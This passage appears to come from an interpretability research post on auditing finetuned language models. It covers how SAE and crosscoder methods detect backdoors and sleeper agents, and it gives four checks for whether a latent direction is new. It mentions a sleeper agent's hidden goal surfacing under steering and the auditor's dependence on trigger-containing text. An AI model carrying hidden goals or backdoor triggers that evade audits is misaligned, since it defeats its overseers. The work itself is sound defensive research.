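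The results also depend on the choice of text. Spanish and multilingual texts brought up colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. Feature-based methods depend on the text too. Bricken and colleagues studied the sleeper agent with SAEs trained on data that included its trigger, and a fifth of Kumar's test prompts contained the backdoor's trigger. The success of these studies doesn't show that an auditor could find a backdoor without text that activates it.

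Internal methods have a clearer advantage once the auditor has a candidate direction. Steering along one of the sleeper agent's latents brought out its hidden goal on a prompt without the trigger, which comparing ordinary answers wouldn't have done. Auditors also need internal methods to determine whether finetuning reused a direction, because a higher score for "chocolate" is compatible with all five outcomes.

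### Checking a claim that a feature is new

Suppose an auditor finds a latent, with decoder direction d, that seems to exist only in the finetuned model. Four checks can test the claim that it is new:

1. Measure the candidate in the starting model. Run both models on the same texts and project their activations onto d, including texts on which the latent doesn't fire. Latent Scaling estimates how much of the latent is present in the starting model on the texts where it does fire. Also train a simple probe for the concept on the starting model, with a second probe on shuffled labels as a control. If the starting model's activations vary along d with the concept, finetuning has reused the direction. If only the probe succeeds, the information is old but d may still be new.

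2. Steer both models along d. Scale the vector to the typical activation length in each model, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues do, so that a difference in size doesn't look like a difference in effect. If the behaviour appears only in the finetuned model, the first check helps to show whether d is new or an old direction with new effects.

3. Compare every result with random directions. For steering, use random vectors of the same length, and also random latents from the same dictionary, since these are closer to directions the model actually uses. If a few old latents seem to add up to d, see how much of a random vector the same number of latents can explain.

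4. Retrain the dictionary with another seed. Train a second crosscoder on the two models and check whether a latent with a similar direction and similar triggers appears again. Then train at least two SAEs on the starting model alone and search each for d. Dictionaries vary so much between seeds that the absence of d from one of them is weak evidence. A close match in any of them, with sensible triggers, would be good evidence that the direction is old.
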